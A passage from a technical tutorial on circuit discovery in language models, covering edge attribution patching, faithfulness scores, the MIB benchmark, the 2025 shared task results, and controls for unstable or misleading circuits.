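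On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. On indirect object identification, the top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand, and EAP-IG did equally well. Ranking heads by gradient size alone worked much worse, so the shared directions account for most of the improvement.

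The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges. A gradient with respect to a head's weights doesn't show which earlier component supplied the head's input or which later one used its output. In path patching, the method's most natural use is to choose senders and receivers before anyone has designed a counterfactual. Patching can then test the connections between them.

### Confirming the top edges

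A gradient score is a good reason to test an edge, but it shouldn't be reported as the edge's effect. The estimates are most reliable when the two prompts differ slightly and the receiver responds almost linearly, as with a head's values or the final residual stream, and least reliable for queries and keys where attention shifts a lot and for edges from the embedding. A large gap between the scores computed with each prompt's gradients is a simple warning sign, as in the saturated example, where the scores are −0.01 and −4.20.

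The following procedure keeps most of the speed:

1. Score all the edges with EAP-IG, or with the average of the two gradients if the model is large.
2. Patch the top few hundred edges exactly, one at a time, along with any that showed the warning sign. For GPT-2 small, testing 300 edges takes less than 1% of the runs that an exhaustive search would need.
3. If an edge has a high EAP-IG score but almost no exact effect, patch it together with other high-scoring edges into the same receiver. The edge may have a substitute.
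4. Run ACDC on the surviving edges. Syed and colleagues found that EAP followed by ACDC recovered the docstring circuit better than EAP alone.
5. Look for important edges among those that scored low. *AtP* does this for nodes by patching random subsets of the low scorers and comparing the runs that include a given node with those that don't. This gives an upper limit on the effect of anything missed, provided that effects roughly add up.

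The fifth step is practical for edges because AutoCircuit can patch hundreds of them in one run. If each subset contains 1% of the edges, 3,000 runs would test each edge about 30 times. An exhaustive search would take more than ten times as many runs.

The exact tests should use different prompts from those that produced the scores, because some edges rank highly only by luck on the original prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues set aside separate test prompts for this reason, whereas earlier studies had usually judged a circuit on the same prompts they used to find it.

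## Checking a circuit made of edges

A search leaves the researcher with a set of edges, most of them chosen because they scored well individually. Testing whether the set can carry the behaviour takes two runs of the model:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt. Along each edge in the circuit, the receiver reads what the sender produces in this run. Along every other edge, it reads the sender's stored counterfactual output.

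The researcher then compares the circuit with the full model, usually by a ratio called faithfulness:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1, or 100%. In the two-component network from earlier, the four-edge circuit that ACDC kept outputs 9. The full network outputs 12, and the network with every edge replaced outputs 0, so the circuit's faithfulness is 75%.

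Some studies leave out $m(\varnothing)$ and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's. If the counterfactual contains three unrelated names, $m(\varnothing)$ is about zero and the two formulas give about the same score. If the counterfactual reverses the right answer, $m(\varnothing)$ is about −3.56 in GPT-2 small. A circuit with no preference between the names then scores 50% by the formula above and 0% by the simpler one.

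Another test is to run the model on the counterfactual prompt and paste in the original outputs of the circuit's components. Miller and colleagues point out that this test is looser, because the original signal can then leave those components along edges outside the circuit.

### Re-testing the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. They kept the outputs of the circuit's heads at the positions where each was supposed to act, and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. The resulting logit difference was 87% of the full model's.

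Miller and colleagues repeated the test with one change at a time:

- Replacing edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. When they also respected the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Using values from a single counterfactual sentence instead of an average lowered the scores. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring token positions lowered the scores.
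- Averaging over more counterfactual sentences raised them.
- Scores were higher for sentences that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ...") than for those that name it second.

A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favor of the right name is larger in the circuit than in the full model. Suppose some edges raise the logit difference by 5.00 in total and others lower it by 1.44, which leaves 3.56. A circuit that keeps all of the first kind, but only enough of the second to lower it by 0.44, has a logit difference of 4.56, or 128% of the full model's. It is as inaccurate a description of the model as a circuit that scores 72%.

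The edge-level test also cuts connections between heads in the circuit if the circuit doesn't list those connections. Since the score went up, these connections probably lower the logit difference on balance. One candidate is the signal that makes the negative name movers suppress "Mary", since the original trace never used those heads as receivers. Whatever the explanation, the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour under the edge-level test with token positions, which comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed. Miller and colleagues think such a result would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to include different edges.

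Scores also vary widely between prompts, which the average doesn't show. In the node-level test, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Because of these extreme scores, averaging the per-prompt percentages gave a much higher result than dividing the average logit differences.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace most of the extreme scores to small denominators. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 0.2 higher than the model's. If the model's logit difference is 3.5, the score is 106%, but if it is 0.01, the score is 2,100%. To test whether averaging edge scores caused the extremes, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, and the extremes remained. The worst ratios tended to occur where the full model's metric hardly differed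 between the original and counterfactual prompts. On those prompts, the difference between circuit and model before dividing tended to be smaller.

This is a good explanation for the outliers, but it probably explains less of the 50-point spread in the middle half, since GPT-2 small has a clear preference on most indirect-object sentences. Reporting the gap in logits next to the percentage would show which prompts the circuit gets wrong and which merely have a small denominator.

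### An edge that belongs to one circuit but not another

To learn which test finds the true circuit when two disagree, Miller and colleagues used the two compiled transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. A compiler called Tracr produced both transformers, so their algorithms are known exactly.

At each position, one of the two models outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. Only one attention head and one MLP layer contribute to the output. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge from the input to this head as part of the correct circuit.

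Whether an edge counts as part of a circuit can depend on what replaces its signal. Suppose an attention head gets only each token's position through an edge. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the signal with its value from another input changes nothing, and the test excludes the edge from the circuit. If zeros replace the signal instead, the head loses the position information and the output goes wrong, so the edge is included.

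ACDC had scored poorly with counterfactual values because the reference circuit was the one for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

Knowing the algorithm doesn't settle which edges form the circuit, because researchers still have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task. They face the same kind of choice in the indirect object task. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information GPT-2 uses to predict that a name should come next, while a counterfactual with other names preserves that information and isolates the choice between "Mary" and "John". Faithfulness scores should always be reported with the type of replacement value, because scores based on different types aren't comparable.

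### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fix the prompts, counterfactuals and metric so that researchers can compare search methods. They also avoid choosing a single circuit size. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark tests the circuits formed by the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

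$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect agreement, so 0 is best. CPR is suited to finding the parts that help the model succeed, while CMD is suited to finding all the parts that affect its answer, including those that hurt its performance.

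A method can do well on both CPR and CMD because the benchmark builds a different set of circuits for each. For CPR, it uses the edges with the highest signed scores, which leaves out those that hurt performance. For CMD, it uses the edges with the largest absolute scores. A single set of circuits with a CPR of 2.30 would have a CMD of at least 1.30.

Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits. Ranking edges at random gives a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. A method gets these scores if its circuits recover nothing even with half of the model's edges, because the benchmark interpolates linearly from there to the complete model. A method that recovers nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would have a CMD of only 0.035. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, nearly ten times the size of the greater-than circuit that ACDC found. A CMD near zero is therefore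 weak evidence that a method finds small circuits.

The table gives CPR and then CMD. The last three rows are entries to a 2025 shared task based on the benchmark, and the organisers scored them on hidden prompts. The other rows use the public test prompts.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
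| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |
| Node scores with integrated gradients | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.18 |
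| Isolating Path Effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Sign filtering | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

Methods that rank nodes usually do badly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so each node adds many edges to the circuit. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, node scores had the best CPR of the benchmark's original methods, at 1.87 compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG with blended prompts.

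The choice of replacement values also affects the results. EAP has a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small when it computes its scores from counterfactual prompts, but 0.29 when it uses averages. The benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual values, so it favours methods that also use them during the search.

### Why exact edge scores can give a worse circuit

Exact edge patching measures each edge's effect, which EAP-IG only estimates. It was the best of the original methods on GPT-2 small, but it did much worse than EAP-IG on Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.01 or 0.02.

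Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its scores noisier. It also tests each edge with all the others intact, so its scores may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

Adding a third signal to the toy transformer that Conmy and colleagues built shows how the second problem can reverse a ranking. Let $a$, $b$ and the new signal $c$ all be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and let the output be

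$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)+0.3\,c.$$

The full output is 1.3, and as before, either $a$ or $b$ is enough for the large first part.

| Edge | Exact effect | EAP-IG score | Output if this is the only edge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 (77%) |
| $b$ | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 (77%) |
| $c$ | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 (23%) |

For a circuit with one edge, ranking edges by their exact effects selects $c$, which recovers 23% of the output. EAP-IG selects $a$ or $b$, which recovers 77%. In a language model, thousands of edges with tiny effects could rank above $a$ and $b$, so even a large circuit would contain neither.

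Each exact effect in the table correctly measures what happens when one edge is missing from an intact model, but the benchmark keeps only a small share of the edges and replaces the rest. EAP-IG may come closer to the benchmark's conditions because it computes gradients partway between the two prompts, where all the signals have changed somewhat.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the learned mask also considers many edges together and wasn't the top method either. The benchmark includes a six-layer transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a known indirect-object circuit, so they could check how highly each method ranked that circuit's edges. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, which should be about 0.5 for a random ranking. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44 and far below EAP-IG's 0.71 to 0.81. Noise from a small sample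 would pull a score towards 0.5, so something must have made exact patching rank the circuit's edges systematically low. Edges that can substitute for one another would do this, but the benchmark doesn't test for the cause.

None of this makes the exact score of an individual edge unreliable. Single-edge patching is the right way to test whether head 8.6 affects head 9.9 through 9.9's query. Choosing a set of edges that can work without the others is a different problem, and exact scores are only one way to approach it.

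### The 2025 shared task

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Because an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some samples and negative on others, Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts many times and dropped edges whose scores didn't have a consistent sign. They also controlled the proportion of helpful edges and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit.

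Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning. To save time, they started Edge Pruning from the EAP-IG scores. This hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three model-task combinations the team entered. Its lead over exact patching on GPT-2 small is smaller than it looks in the table. On the hidden prompts, the ensemble scored 2.43 and exact patching scored 2.39, and exact patching had the better CMD (0.01 against 0.03).

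Sign filtering did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to tell a stable sign from an unstable one.

The organisers found no clear winner when they published these standings in November 2025, and kept the leaderboard open for new entries. They didn't compare running times, and many entries cover only a few of the models and tasks. For a new model, EAP-IG is still a sensible default, since it does fairly well almost everywhere and takes little computation.

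### Matching each failure to a control

A circuit can have a good faithfulness score for bad reasons, and most of them leave signs that a researcher can look for.

| Problem | How it shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that can replace one another | Patching either edge does nothing, but the behaviour disappears when both are missing | Patch the edges together |
| Edges that cancel | Faithfulness above 100%, or a jump when one edge joins the circuit | Add left-out edges back in groups and measure the distance from 100% |
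| Mixtures of signals that no prompt produces | The result depends on the replacement value | Repeat the test with another counterfactual and with averages |
| A lucky threshold | Faithfulness gets worse as the circuit grows | Test a range of sizes |
| A lucky sample | New prompts give different edges | Resample the prompts and test on held-out ones |
| A test that is too easy | Other sets of edges do as well | Compare with random and next-ranked edges |

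Miller and colleagues showed how much the replacement value can matter in a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With averages replacing everything outside the circuit, guessing would give 33% accuracy. When they instead used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. This doesn't refute the original work on the circuit, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate everything it needs. But it shows that a score of zero can come from the material outside the circuit.

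Wu and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. On one prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the full model's effect by 27%, and larger circuits missed it by as much as 80 times the effect. They suggest reporting the worst error among all circuits of the chosen size or larger, so that a small circuit can't score well by chance. Averages over many prompts are less erratic, but the same precaution helps whenever a researcher picks the smallest circuit that passes a threshold.

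### Random edges and other controls in the animacy circuits

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran most of these controls on a single set of circuits. Their prompts end just before a noun. "The bridge was inspected by the" is likely to continue with a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as "storm". The metric is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for inanimate things.

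One study used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and chose the smallest circuit in each model with at least 85% faithfulness. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's edges, and the other models' circuits contained between 7% and 13%. Each search used 500 pairs of prompts, and the test used about 4,000 others.

Random sets of edges of the same size recovered practically nothing. This control detects a broken test or a circuit that is far too large, but it is easy to pass, because even a random half of a model's edges recovers almost nothing in the benchmark.

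Punzo and colleagues therefore added a harder comparison between the 20 highest-ranked edges and other sets of 20 from among the edges ranked 21 to 200. Replacing only the top 20 in the full model reduced faithfulness to between 1% and 6%. The other sets were consecutive blocks and 100 random draws, and replacing even the most damaging of them left faithfulness at 58% in Qwen and about 70% or more in the other models.

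It is less clear why these edges are special. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-scoring edges connects the embedding to the first MLP layer. Replacing that edge is almost the same as changing the verb in the prompt, which would reverse the model's preference whatever the later layers do. The control shows that the model needs these edges to read the verb, which is a weaker result than finding a mechanism for animacy.

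They also looked for a backup circuit by deleting the whole circuit and searching the remaining edges. The best result had a faithfulness of 0.04%. This is a good check for substitutes like the backup name movers, although it would miss any that the search method can't detect.

The held-out prompts had the same form as the ones used in the search, so Punzo and colleagues also tried new ones. They took passive sentences from an existing dataset, and they changed the expected answers from common nouns to names. The table shows accuracy when both changed at once:

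| Model | Full model | Animacy circuit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 86% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 94% | 52% |

With only the sentences changed, the GPT-2 and Llama circuits still scored over 90%, but Qwen's scored 33%. Testing on held-out prompts from the same template would not have shown this difference.

### Circuits that change with the sample

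To compare circuits from different samples, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or about 0.67.

When Punzo and colleagues repeated their search on three samples, the index was between 0.8 and 1.0. Such stability isn't typical. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the prompts for three standard tasks 100 times and found that the circuits changed substantially in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The animacy prompts probably gave steadier results because they share one template and the search used only those on which the model had a clear preference.

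The instability comes from variation between prompts as well as from gradient estimates. Méloux and colleagues also computed the exact effect of every edge on every indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, and these effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. An edge's average effect therefore has sampling error even when each measurement is exact. Choosing a cut-off magnifies small errors, because an edge just above the cut-off in one sample can fall just below it in the next.

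Better estimates can reduce some of the variation. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts the same weight, as if the sender's output changed evenly along the way. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change that occurs in that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big),$$

where $a$ is one entry of the sender's output and $x^0,\dots,x^K$ are the blended prompts. Suppose $a$ rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the first of two steps, and the gradient is 10 in that step and 0 in the next. The new score is 10, while EAP-IG gives 5. On samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits from this method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, with about the same faithfulness.

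The circuit found for a task can depend on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. In one case, they patched one prompt's circuit on another prompt to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

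They conclude that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase any task in countless ways. That may be too pessimistic, since two circuits can share few edges and still work similarly, as the earlier study of objects in boxes suggested. But a circuit found on a mixture of templates may describe none of them well, so it is safer to search each template separately and then compare the circuits.

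*Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the related worry that a circuit which changes with the dataset may reflect accidental features of the examples. It proposes guarantees that a circuit's structure will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. Without such a guarantee, a researcher can repeat the whole search on resampled prompts and report how often each edge appears. An edge found in 95 of 100 searches is a much better basis for a claim about the model than one found in 55, even if the published circuit includes both.
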